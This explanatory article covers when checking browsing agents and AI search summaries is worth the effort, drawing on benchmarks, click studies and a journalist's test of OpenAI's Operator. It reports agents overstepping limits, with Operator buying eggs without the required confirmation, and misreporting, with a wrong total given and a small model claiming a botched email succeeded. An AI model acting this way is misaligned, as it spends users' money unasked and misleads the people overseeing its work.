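# Trust and verification of automated browsing: why users stop checking and how small errors compound

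## What a browsing agent hands back, and when checking it is worth the effort

A browsing agent is an AI system that carries out a user's request by reading web pages and acting on them, which can include clicking, typing and buying. If a user asks for a hotel in Lisbon under €150 a night, the agent opens a travel site, enters the dates, sorts the results, and then either reports what it found or books the room. An AI summary is a simpler product, an answer that a model writes from web pages, usually with links to some of them. In both cases the user no longer reads the pages. This saves time, but the system can misread a price or date, and the user won't see the page that would have shown the mistake. Such mistakes can happen without an attacker, and are a separate problem from hostile pages that hijack an agent.

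Sellers use the word "agent" loosely. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) collected 102 consumer products advertised as agents and listed four properties, at least some of which a real agent should have: the user delegates decisions to it; it acts in some environment instead of only producing text; it alternates reasoning and action over many steps; and the user can supervise it, step in and recover from its mistakes. A browsing agent has all four, at least in principle, while an AI summary has almost none.

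### The loop and its weak points

A browsing agent repeats a short cycle. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (NorthCUA Team, 2026) describes this cycle for the team's computer-operating models, which observe the current state of the software, take an action, and use the result to decide what to do next. On the web, the agent observes a screenshot and the document object model, the structured description of a page's text, links and buttons that the browser keeps in memory.

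A browsing agent can take only a few kinds of action. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), a test of 300 tasks on 20 replica websites, lets its basic agents click, fill in a field, choose from a menu, scroll, go to an address and go back, and gives them a few extra tools for audio and video. The agent keeps acting until it sends the user a message, declares the task done or runs out of steps (50 in that test). The user then gets a final report and usually a trace, a record of the agent's steps in text, screenshots and links.

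Errors can enter at any point in the cycle. Some of the failed runs in *WebArena-Pro* came from simple misreadings. On a task about the duration of folk songs, one agent answered 00:00 when the correct answer was 33:22. Another agent, asked to count how often a rapper appeared in a video holding a Sprite, reported 11 times instead of 9.

An agent can read a page correctly and still click in the wrong place. *WebFovea* (2026) examines this problem in agents that work from screenshots and act through pixel coordinates. Small controls are especially hard to locate. When the target was less than 16 pixels wide or tall, the largest NorthCUA model found the right spot 92.1% of the time and the smallest 53.4%. When the control was missing from the screen, the largest model declined to point at anything in 75.9% of trials and guessed in the rest.

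Agents guess about larger things too. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from untidy receipts. The agents tended to guess when they should have asked the user, and to lose track of conditions the user had stated at the start. Newer models may do better. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome.

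A wrong assumption is harder to spot than a wrong number, because every later step is consistent with it. In *WebArena-Pro*, one agent built a complete table of product ratings for the Gadget category when the task was for Electronics. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the two best models in the test, concluded that a page called "my summer vacation" did not exist and stopped. The other agents found the page and published it.

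The agent's final report can also be wrong. Qwen 3.6 27B, a small model and far from the best in the test, had to email a colleague that Spotify Premium costs C$11.99 a month. It used the wrong address, gave the price as $9.99, clicked Send and reported that the task was complete. A user who read only that report would have had no reason to check the work.

Each new observation gives an agent a chance to notice that its last step went wrong, but XLANG Lab and collaborators found that agents used under 7% of their budget to detect and repair their own errors. Agents also have fewer of these chances when they batch actions for speed. The NorthCUA software lets a model issue several actions in one response and runs them in order, which saves time on a long form, but the model makes no new decisions between the first field and the last.

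### Answers and completed actions

A browsing agent hands back either an answer or a completed action. An answer ("the cheapest direct flight is £212") does no harm until somebody acts on it, and the user can still check the price on the airline's page. With a completed action, the agent has already changed something outside the conversation, such as by placing an order, emailing a colleague or paying an airline. Shome and colleagues single out this difference, noting that when an agent acts for a user, a breakdown can compound across steps and end in an action that is irreversible or hard to recover from.

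Actions can be irreversible in different ways. Some, like sending an email, are final immediately. Others can be undone until a deadline, like a hotel booking with free cancellation until Thursday, so when the user notices the error matters as much as the error itself. Even a refundable purchase can take an afternoon to undo, and the user has to notice the mistake before they can fix it.

Answers and actions also need different evidence. A user can check an answer on the source page, but has to check an action by looking at the state of the account, such as the order history, the sent folder, or the booking under the airline's own reference number. Kerboua and colleagues grade their agents partly by querying the website's database to see, for instance, whether a booking exists. In one run, an agent gathered the right details for a sales order and filled in the form, but ran out of steps with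 the order still marked "Not Saved". The company had no order, even though the task looked nearly finished on screen.

### Words for checking and for failing to check

*Verification* means comparing an output with evidence that could show it to be wrong, such as checking the dates in a hotel's confirmation against a calendar. Rereading the agent's summary doesn't count, because the summary would repeat any date the agent had misread. The *verification cost* is the time and effort a check takes, say five minutes to log in, find the booking and read the cancellation terms. It can outweigh the benefit of using an agent. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, note that when an agent's record of its work is cumbersome, people either put less effort into checking or spend longer checking than they would have spent doing the task themselves.

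Checking is necessary mostly because of *silent errors*, mistakes that produce no warning and leave the result looking finished. For example, an agent might return a confirmation for 12 June when the user asked for 12 July. If a page crashes or the agent gives up, the user already knows that something went wrong.

*Overreliance* is accepting an AI output that is wrong, as when the user forwards that June confirmation to the rest of the party. Two habits can lead to it, both named in older research on people who work with automated equipment, especially pilots. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for other evidence. For example, a user might take the fare that the agent calls cheapest without checking the airline's own site, which is open in the next tab. *Complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked, as when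 a user who has received ten correct grocery orders approves the eleventh without opening the basket. Either habit can go on for months without harm, and it results in overreliance only when the user accepts a wrong output.

Trust is the user's belief that the agent will get things right, while reliance is accepting its output and moving on. The two often occur together, but a user in a hurry will rely on an agent they have a low opinion of, and a user who thinks highly of the agent may still check a £2,000 booking because of the sum involved. So a questionnaire in which people say they distrust AI is poor evidence of whether they open the links. Less reliance is not always better, either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, so a user who redoes every correct task by hand also fails that standard.

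### When a check pays

Whether a particular check is worth making depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the output contains an error, *L* the loss that the error would cause, *q* the chance that the check catches it, and *c* the cost of the check. A user who does not check expects to lose *p* × *L*. A user who does check pays *c* for certain and still suffers the errors that slip through, for an expected total of *c* + (1 − *q*) × *p* × *L*. The second figure is lower than the first whenever

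*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*

In a hypothetical example, an agent runs an errand on which a mistake would waste $50. A check catches 80% of mistakes and takes a few minutes, which the user values at $2. If the agent gets one errand in five wrong, the check is worth 0.8 × 0.20 × $50 = $8, four times its cost. If the agent improves to one mistake in fifty errands, the same check is worth only $0.80, and a sensible user stops checking. The check breaks even at an error rate of 5%.

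Then the user asks the same agent to book a $2,000 holiday. Only the stake has changed, and the check is now worth $32. A user who has stopped checking out of habit loses an average of $30 per booking. In a hundred such bookings, two would go wrong, and checking them all would cost $200 and save about $3,200. Checking a hundred of the $50 errands would also cost $200 but save only $80. The user was right to stop checking the errands but loses money by not checking the holiday, even though the two decisions feel much the same.

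The rule can mislead, mainly when its inputs are wrong. *L* should include only the loss that the check can still prevent. Once a non-refundable payment has gone through, even a perfect check prevents almost none of the loss, so the same five minutes of checking are worth far more before the purchase than after it. *q* depends on what the user checks the result against. Carefully rereading the agent's summary may catch close to 0% of misread dates, however long it takes. The rule also assumes that losing a given amount of money is equally serious for everyone. Someone for whom $2,000 is two months' rent has good reason to check at stakes well below the rule's threshold.

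The quantity *p* is hard to estimate. Users judge it from experience, but those who don't check won't notice silent errors. After ten errands without a complaint, all ten may have been correct, or one may have used a wrong delivery address that hasn't caused a problem yet. Users need *p* to decide whether to check, but checking is the main way to learn it.

### How often the best agents succeed

*WebArena-Pro*, a benchmark published in November 2026, gives an outside estimate of how often agents complete their tasks. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, tied for first place with 62.3% of tasks completed. On the 26 travel tasks, the closest in the set to a consumer booking, Codex completed 57.7% and Claude Code 50.0%. A task counted as a success only if it passed every item on a human-written checklist. When software could not settle an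 item, a second model judged whether the agent's work was correct. This judge agreed with human graders on 89.5% of items, so small differences between agents mean little.

Results on WebArena-Verified, a set of 812 website tasks, are somewhat higher. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* gives 71.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 70.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73.9% for the company's own largest model, all from the company's own tests. That last model completed 583 of the 764 tasks that stayed on one site (76.3%), but only 17 of the 48 that required carrying information from one site to another (35.4%), as comparing prices usually does. In *Fara-1.5* (2026), models of every size also succeed less often on longer runs, no doubt partly because harder tasks take more steps.

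Reported scores are much higher on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, covering shopping, travel, finance and government services. *Browser Agent Leaderboards*, maintained by the browser infrastructure seller Steel.dev, lists scores of 97.0% for the commercial agent Browser Use Cloud and 93.0% for GPT-5.4, a model several releases old. Steel.dev warns on its *Online-Mind2Web* page that human graders and different judge models can give the same agent different scores.

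An agent's measured success also depends heavily on what counts as done. On *OSWorld 2.0*, which covers desktop programs as well as websites, the best agent at publication in June 2026 fully completed 20.6% of tasks. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* lists 41.7% for the later Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 77.9% on the same tasks with credit for partial progress. The newest headline figure, 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the revised OSWorld 2.1, reported in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, also includes partial credit. Partial credit is a fair way to compare models, but it is a poor guide for a traveller, because a trip booked with the right hotel and flight in the wrong month would earn most of the marks. On *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, the pass rate of Claude Opus 5.5 over the same 77 tasks fell from 85.7% to 11.7% as the score required for a pass rose through five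 settings.

None of these failure rates gives *p* for an ordinary errand. Kerboua and colleagues excluded any task that a model solved at the first attempt, so their set is skewed toward hard tasks. One agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.3% on it and 77.0% on an easier set kept for development. Users can also spot some failures without checking, because the agent refuses or asks a question.

Still, the rule's result depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. At the 3% failure rate of the Online-Mind2Web leader, checking a $50 errand is worth $1.20, and the user should skip it. At the 38% rate from *WebArena-Pro*, the check is worth about $15. For the $2,000 holiday, the two figures are $48 and roughly $600, and either easily justifies the five-minute check.

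## Google's AI Overviews: the cited sources that few people open

Opening a source under an AI summary takes one click and perhaps a minute of reading, much less than verifying a hotel booking. If people checked whenever checking was easy, they would check these sources. Google's AI Overviews, the most widely used of these summaries, launched in 2024 and usually appear above the ordinary search results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Overviews on medical questions, puts their audience at 2.5 billion people a month.

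### What 900 people did after searching

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, tracked the browsing of 900 US adults with an app that logged the address and time of each page they visited. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the panel's Google searches from March 2025, which came to 91,121 visits and 68,879 distinct queries. The log did not contain the pages, so the researchers reran every query in April and saved the results. About 18% of the queries produced an Overview.

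When a search page had an AI Overview, panelists clicked a source cited in it on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an Overview and 16% of pages without one. Pew counted a session as over when someone left the browser for at least five seconds, which may include people who only switched to another program.

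The 1% figure is slightly uncertain. Pew matched clicks against only the first three sources in each Overview, so it missed clicks on sources further down the expanded list. But Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) explains that if a link appeared in both the Overview and the ordinary results, a click on it counted toward the Overview, which pushes the figure up. An Overview from April may also differ from the one the panelist saw in March. These errors are much too small to make clicking on sources common.

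Comparing pages with and without Overviews is harder, because Google doesn't show them at random. In Pew's data, 8% of one- or two-word searches produced an Overview, compared with 53% of searches with ten words or more. Someone who types "facebook" wants to go to Facebook and will click, while someone who types "how many ounces are in a pound" wants a number and may leave as soon as they see it, with or without an Overview.

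Chapekis and colleagues used a regression to separate the Overview from the kind of query and the habits of the person searching. In simplified form, the model for clicks is

log odds of a click = *a* + *u* + *b* × (Overview present) + terms for the query

The odds are the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click. All panelists share the starting level *a*, *u* adjusts it for each panelist, and *b* measures the difference associated with an Overview. The query terms cover the query's length, whether it starts with a question word, and whether it contains both a noun and a verb. In the model, the Overview's association with clicking can also vary with these features.

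The estimate of *b* was −0.68, so an Overview is associated with roughly half the odds of a click on a short keyword search. The drop is smaller for longer queries. In a matching model for ending the session, an Overview is associated with 20 to 30% higher odds of stopping for queries that begin with a question word, and 60% or more for other queries. People who ask a question often leave after one page even without an Overview.

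A panelist whose tendency to click was one standard deviation above average had about five times the average panelist's odds of clicking. That difference was larger than the one between pages with and without an Overview.

These results don't show that Overviews cause people to click less. The regression can only adjust for features the researchers measured, and the searches "ethanol boiling point" and "ethanol suppliers near me" differ in ways that word counts don't capture. If Google tends to show Overviews for queries with quick answers, people would click less on those pages even without the Overview. For this reason, Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim.

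For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited US Chrome users in January 2026 and randomly assigned them to groups. For 374 people, a browser extension removed every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% of people in both groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

On searches where Google produced an Overview, people who saw it averaged 0.38 clicks to outside sites per search, while people whose extension hid it averaged 0.61. The share of searches with no outside click was 72% with the Overview and 54% without. On searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups behaved alike, as one would expect if the Overview caused the difference. The effect came almost entirely from Overviews at the very top of the page.

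In a later summary of the work, Agarwal and Sen report a 39.8% drop in clicks and say that links inside Overviews accounted for about 8% of all clicks. Pew's percentages imply a similar share, about one in nine clicks on pages with an Overview.

### What a missing click means

Without an Overview, people often have to click a result to get the answer. When an Overview already answers the question, they can still click to check the answer or read more. The fall from 15% to 8% is therefore mostly a fall in ordinary reading. The 1% is closer to a rate of checking, though it also includes people who believed the Overview and wanted more detail.

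Pew's log would not show whether a person who didn't click a source needed to check it. Someone who half remembers that a film came out in 1994 would gain little from opening the source if the Overview gives the same year. For someone settling a bet over dinner, the answer may matter too little to justify even a ten-second check. But a third person might read the wrong deadline for a visa application and leave just as quickly.

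Satisfaction ratings can't reveal errors that users don't notice. In the experiment by Agarwal and Sen, people with and without Overviews gave almost identical ratings for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it. Agarwal and Sen take this as a sign that Overviews bring users no measurable benefit. The ratings also show that people with Overviews felt no worse informed despite opening far fewer outside pages, but they don't measure whether those people actually were worse informed.

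### What people say about checking

People describe themselves as much more careful. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public-service campaigns. Seventy per cent thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. One question asked respondents to describe in their own words whether, why and how they check its output. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. Another 24% said they rarely or never check.

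Respondents who check gave reasons such as having caught mistakes before or having to send the result to a client. Those who don't check said they use AI only for unimportant things, have come to trust it, or want to save time. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Respondents wanted advice on how to check, but disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes.

The 75% and the 1% can both be right, because the survey counts people and Pew counts visits. About 58% of Pew's panel, or some 520 people, saw at least one Overview in March, averaging about 24 queries with an Overview each. At a click rate of 1%, the average person opens a cited source once every three or four months. If three-quarters of these people opened one every three months and the rest never did, Pew would still have recorded a rate of about 1%, and 75% of them could truthfully have told a survey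 that they sometimes check.

People can also check an answer without clicking its links. Kelley and colleagues found that 25% of those who answered compare the output with other sources, often by running a new search. Pew's log counts a new search as continuing to use Google, and usually counts typing in a trusted site's address as leaving for a different site, so neither would add to the 1%. People claim much less checking when asked specifically about links. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to them.

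The survey also covered generative AI in general, including work tasks. A respondent who carefully checks a chatbot's draft of a client report may never think to check an Overview, because it appears unasked during an ordinary search. Some respondents probably also overstate how carefully they check.

Even people who truthfully say they check may check the wrong answers. Eleven per cent of respondents said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This catches an absurd answer but not a museum closing time that is off by an hour, which looks normal.

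### Chatbots, and who checks them

Chatbot users rarely open sources either, even when asked to judge the answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave 12 undergraduates questions to ask nine chatbots and told them to evaluate the accuracy of each answer. The instructions did not mention the references. The researchers recorded how often students hovered over a reference, which often brings up a preview, and how often they clicked one. Both rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

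The students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even with chatbots whose references the researchers had rated as poor. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, and a mouse cursor doesn't show what someone has read. Still, the students had a click rate of 12% even though their task was to assess accuracy, which suggests that Pew's 1% isn't specific to Google's page design.

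Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied why some people check a chatbot's answers and others don't. They gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a web search button or use any other site, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. About half the participants had a neutral chatbot, and the rest had a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis.

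Checking was mostly a personal habit, and differences between the questions explained almost none of it. Eighty-two participants visited at least one non-AI website for every one of the six questions, and 63 did so for none. Participants were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. People who trusted chatbots more visited fewer outside sites but sent more messages to the chatbot that had given the answer, which is little better as a check than rereading the answer.

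Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked. But when the answer was wrong, the odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. The effect was weaker across right and wrong answers together, and could have been due to chance. Yazan and colleagues suggest that participants who found conflicting sources sided with the friendlier one. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, and only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whom to trust.

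These participants checked far more than Pew's panelists, probably because every question had a search button and they knew the researchers were tracking them. But only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited were links the chatbot had supplied. People who wanted to check found their own sources, which supports the idea that Pew's click rate misses some checking.

However, visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not make participants more accurate, partly because the researchers chose wrong answers that were common in search results. For example, many pages name Asian elephants as the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, although bottlenose dolphins had done so five years earlier. A participant who checked that question could easily find a page that confirmed the mistake, and so had a low chance of catching it.

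Participants who consulted other AI tools scored higher. But individual participants did no better on questions where they consulted more of these tools, so the difference may come from the kind of person who seeks a second AI opinion.

### How often the answers are wrong

How much harm unchecked reading does depends on the error rate, and published rates vary widely because researchers count different things. The highest rates come from news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or incorrect attribution, in 31%, and major accuracy problems in 20%.

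The 20% matters more than the 45% to a reader deciding whether to believe an answer. Gemini also raises the average considerably. According to the EBU and BBC, 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing issue, while every other assistant was below 25%. These results call for some caution because the graders worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for readers. The assistants had also improved. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the share of answers to questions about BBC news with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in the new one.

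A more recent test of Overviews themselves gives a lower error rate. The AI company Oumi, working for the *New York Times*, ran SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, through Google and used AI models to judge the Overviews. According to The Decoder, the test covered 4,326 searches, and the share of correct Overviews rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer model.

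Over the same months, the links became less useful for checking. According to The Decoder, the share of correct answers that readers could not verify from the linked sources rose from 37% to 56%. In the later round, 39% of Overviews were both correct and fully supported by their sources. Google said the study had "serious holes" and that SimpleQA doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi also sells tools for detecting unsupported claims, so it has an interest in finding them.

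*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) broke 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims and found clear support in the cited pages for 84.6% of them. Oumi's figure for individual claims was lower, at 67%. Some of the gap must come from the questions, since obscure facts are harder to source. Oumi also defined support differently. It compared each claim with the passage that the link highlights, so a claim backed by another paragraph of the same page could count as unsupported. The 2026 audit could draw on the wider text of the page. A reader who opens the link and reads only the highlighted passage is checking the claim more as Oumi did.

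By Oumi's figures, 52% of Overviews were correct but not fully supported by their sources, and 9% were wrong. Even if every wrong Overview also lacked full support, only about 15% of those without full support would be wrong. A reader who finds a gap between an Overview and its sources would therefore usually be looking at a correct answer, but would need to search further to find out. Checking the links is more work than it seems, which may be one reason people stop doing it.

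Comparing an Overview with its sources doesn't reveal every fault. *Does the Citation Matter?* describes an earlier audit of Overviews on baby care and pregnancy, in which the vast majority lacked basic medical safeguards. Every sentence in such an answer can match its source even though the answer omits a warning the reader needed.

Searches that start from a false assumption are another weak point. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, August 2026) describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They wrote 30 questions around false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question, reported in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods, but the AI summaries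 above search results did worse. Someone who already believes the claim has little reason to open a source when the summary agrees with them.

### How summaries shift opinions

A summary can influence people without stating anything false, by covering only one side of a question. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, using 2,004 participants and mock search pages on four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, others had one that stressed harms, and a control group saw no summary. The researchers also placed the summary at either the top or the middle of the page. Participants then rated their attitude to the issue, their own intentions and their support for related policies.

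Attitudes moved toward the side the summary took, by 0.25 standard deviations for benefit summaries and 0.27 for harm summaries. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the control group to about its 60th percentile, which is modest for one person but considerable across a large audience. Summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes somewhat more than those in the middle.

The summaries had a less consistent effect on what people planned to do. Harm summaries changed intentions by 0.21 standard deviations and policy support by 0.23, while the changes from benefit summaries could have been due to chance. Xu and colleagues measured stated intentions, so their experiment doesn't show whether the summaries would have led anyone to buy or avoid a product.

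Summaries generally had more influence on participants who trusted AI. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people with high trust in chatbots were also the least likely to visit an outside website, so the readers most open to a one-sided summary may rarely read other sources.

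## OpenAI's Operator and the eggs: small misreadings on a shopping errand

A browsing agent, unlike an AI summary, can act on its own mistake before the user sees it. This happened to Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* technology columnist, in February 2025 while he was testing Operator, one of the first browsing agents sold to consumers. OpenAI offered it as a preview to subscribers who paid $200 a month. Users typed a request into a chat window and could watch the agent move a cursor around its own web browser.

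Operator was an early product that OpenAI has since built into ChatGPT Agent, as Shome and colleagues note. Today's agents are more capable but can still fail in similar ways. In 2026, for example, a small model in *WebArena-Pro* emailed a colleague the wrong Spotify price and then reported success.

The details of the purchase come from Fowler's column, which the NZ Herald republished. *Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists no other report. Fowler wasn't watching during the purchase and had to reconstruct part of what happened, but OpenAI confirmed to him that Operator had made a mistake.

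### From a price search to a purchase

Fowler asked Operator where he could get a dozen eggs delivered for the lowest price and gave it his address. The agent needed access to grocery delivery services, so he provided his logins. He didn't think at the time about the credit cards saved in those accounts, which the agent could now use.

Operator first found a dozen eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to see the final price. Operator switched to Instacart, another delivery service, and stopped sending messages as it clicked around. Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase on Instacart.

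Operator bought a dozen large white eggs for $13.19. Delivery ($7.99), service fees ($4), a priority fee ($3), a tip ($3) and a bag (25 cents) brought the total to $31.43. Operator then reported the total as $19.68.

### Where a check would have stopped it

The agent's first error was leaving Mercato without calculating the cost of an order there. Four dozen eggs at $5.99 a dozen come to $23.96, which meets the minimum. Even for someone who wanted only one dozen, buying four there would have been cheaper than the Instacart order unless Mercato's delivery and other charges exceeded $7.47. Fowler was still at his computer and could have insisted on a total before the agent moved on. But as far as he knew, no money was at stake yet, and the next shop might have been cheaper.

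On Instacart, the agent chose eggs that cost more than twice as much as the ones it had already found. If it had stopped and shown Fowler both baskets with fees included, roughly as he had asked, he could have caught the error in under a minute.

Placing the order was the most serious error, since Fowler had asked only for information. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, but it didn't ask for his. Someone watching the browser window could still have stopped the order at the checkout page, the last chance to prevent the loss. OpenAI told Fowler it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that his case was not the only one.

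The last error was the reported total of $19.68, which was $11.75 too low. Fowler suspects that Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees. That may be part of the explanation, but no combination of the charges he lists adds up to $19.68, so the agent can't simply have left out a fee or two. Users can compare the report with the card charge in a few seconds. By then they have paid for the eggs, but they learn what the eggs cost and that the agent's reports can be wrong.

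Walking away was reasonable given what Fowler knew. He had asked for an answer, and a wrong answer about eggs does little harm, so the possible loss, *L* in the rule for when checking is worthwhile, seemed close to zero. His logins had raised *L* without his noticing. An agent with access to a saved card can cause a loss on any errand, even one that involves no buying, so a user estimating *L* should count everything the agent can do while logged in.

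### The missing minus sign

In the same week, Fowler asked Operator to find a less expensive plan in his Comcast internet account. Once he had logged in, the agent took about two minutes to report one for $13 a month. He was paying $68, so this seemed much too low. He looked in the agent's browser window and saw that Operator had missed a minus sign. Comcast was offering the plan at "-$13" compared with his current one, or about $55 a month.

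Fowler then asked for the full price, including taxes and fees. This time the agent gave the right total. It also found in the fine print that the price would go up by $16 after an introductory period, which would turn a saving of $13 a month into an extra cost of about $3.

Fowler caught the $13 because he knew his own bill, and that absurd mistake led him to a plausible one that would have cost him money. If Operator had read the minus sign correctly and reported a saving of $13 a month, the offer would have looked normal. He might have accepted it without asking another question and learned about the increase when it appeared on a bill.

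The reported total of $19.68 for the eggs was also plausible. It is a lot for a dozen eggs, but delivery is expensive, and Fowler had already called finding cheap eggs in his neighbourhood an impossible task. Without the card alert, he would have had little reason to question the figure.

Participants in the user study by Shome and colleagues reacted similarly. Several doubted the agents, especially when a value conflicted with their expectations or seemed too good to be true. Focusing on surprising results makes sense when time is limited, because they are more likely to be wrong than ordinary ones. But this only works when users know roughly what figure to expect, and someone who had never paid for home internet might have believed the $13 plan was real.

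Checking only odd results also makes users underestimate how often the agent is wrong. Suppose an agent reports 100 prices and gets ten wrong, three of them absurdly so. A user who checks only what looks odd catches those three and concludes that the agent is wrong 3% of the time. Of the 97 prices the user accepts, seven are wrong, or about 7%.

In the earlier example of a $50 errand, a check that costs $2 is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 5%. A user who believes the rate is 3% will skip the check, even though it would be worth about $2.90 on the results that look fine.

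### Errors that users do not notice

Shome and colleagues watched 31 people use Operator or a rival agent, Manus, in one-hour video sessions. Each participant attempted two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before.

Fourteen of the 31 users ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Many of those using Operator did not notice that anything had gone wrong. "I didn't realize it was failing," one said. The agent generally froze without an error message, and users blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves.

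The participants had better conditions for noticing errors than most users at home. The researchers had chosen tasks they knew the agents could do, and an interviewer regularly asked participants what they thought was happening. A frozen screen should also be easier to spot than a wrong price in a finished itinerary. But all the participants were new to agents, and some would presumably learn to recognise a stalled one. The figure of 14 mostly reflects breakdowns and is not a count of wrong prices or dates that participants accepted.

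Participants rated Operator generously, giving it an average of 88.8 out of 100 for holiday planning on a standard usability questionnaire. It averaged only 69.8 for slides, where presentation websites frequently blocked it. Users seem to mark an agent down when it visibly struggles.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) draws on a much larger set of complaints. The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to find what they call delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task differently from how the user expected. They found 6,623 such failures and sorted them into 23 categories. The table shows the five largest categories that concern progress, instructions or reporting, and the category for acting without permission.

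| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected course or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Misreported its own actions | 10.3% |
| Used far more resources than the task needed | 9.1% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |

Operator took a consequential step without Fowler's approval when it bought the eggs, and it then misreported the result. Misreporting is a particular problem because many users rely on the agent's report to decide whether anything needs checking. In one of the Reddit accounts, an agent reported 15 files as updated, and the user discovered only later that one had not been.

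These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often an agent will fail. Most of the posts came from communities focused on coding or on running models, where people use agents differently than shoppers do. The model that sorted the posts also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found. Mittal and colleagues left out failures of pure ability, so a misread minus sign would probably not have counted. The biggest gap is errors that users never noticed, since they couldn't have posted about them.

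To get around this, the researchers surveyed 73 experienced agent users and first asked them to recall a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. But when they were shown short scenarios, each category matched at least one person's experience. For example, 81% of those asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

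A user's memory is therefore a poor guide to *p*, the chance of an error, even for mistakes the user did see.

Participants also rated how serious each kind of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 categories, they tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. They rated both misreported actions and consequential steps taken without asking as serious and hard to notice.

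These ratings are opinions, and each category had only 14 to 17 raters. People may also have rated a failure as serious because they imagined it going undetected. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did those who only found it plausible. But people can only report failures they noticed, so the experienced group leaves out everyone who had the same failure and never found out.

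### How errors come to light

Fowler learned about the eggs through an alert from his card company. The alert didn't depend on Operator's account of what it had done, and he didn't have to suspect a problem to receive it. Mittal and colleagues recommend building some of this independence into the agent's interface by showing users evidence from the system, such as screenshots or a short video replay. One of their survey participants already reviewed every code change directly because the agent's summary might be wrong.

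A card alert is a limited check because it arrives after the payment, when all that is left to settle is whether the user can cancel the order and who pays for the mistake. It also reveals much less when the user expects a charge. Fowler knew at once that something was wrong because he hadn't asked Operator to buy anything. If he had, an alert for $31.43 would have seemed to confirm that the errand had gone well, unless he compared it with the price he had agreed to. Even that comparison can miss an error, since a hotel booked for the wrong month can cost exactly what the traveller expected.

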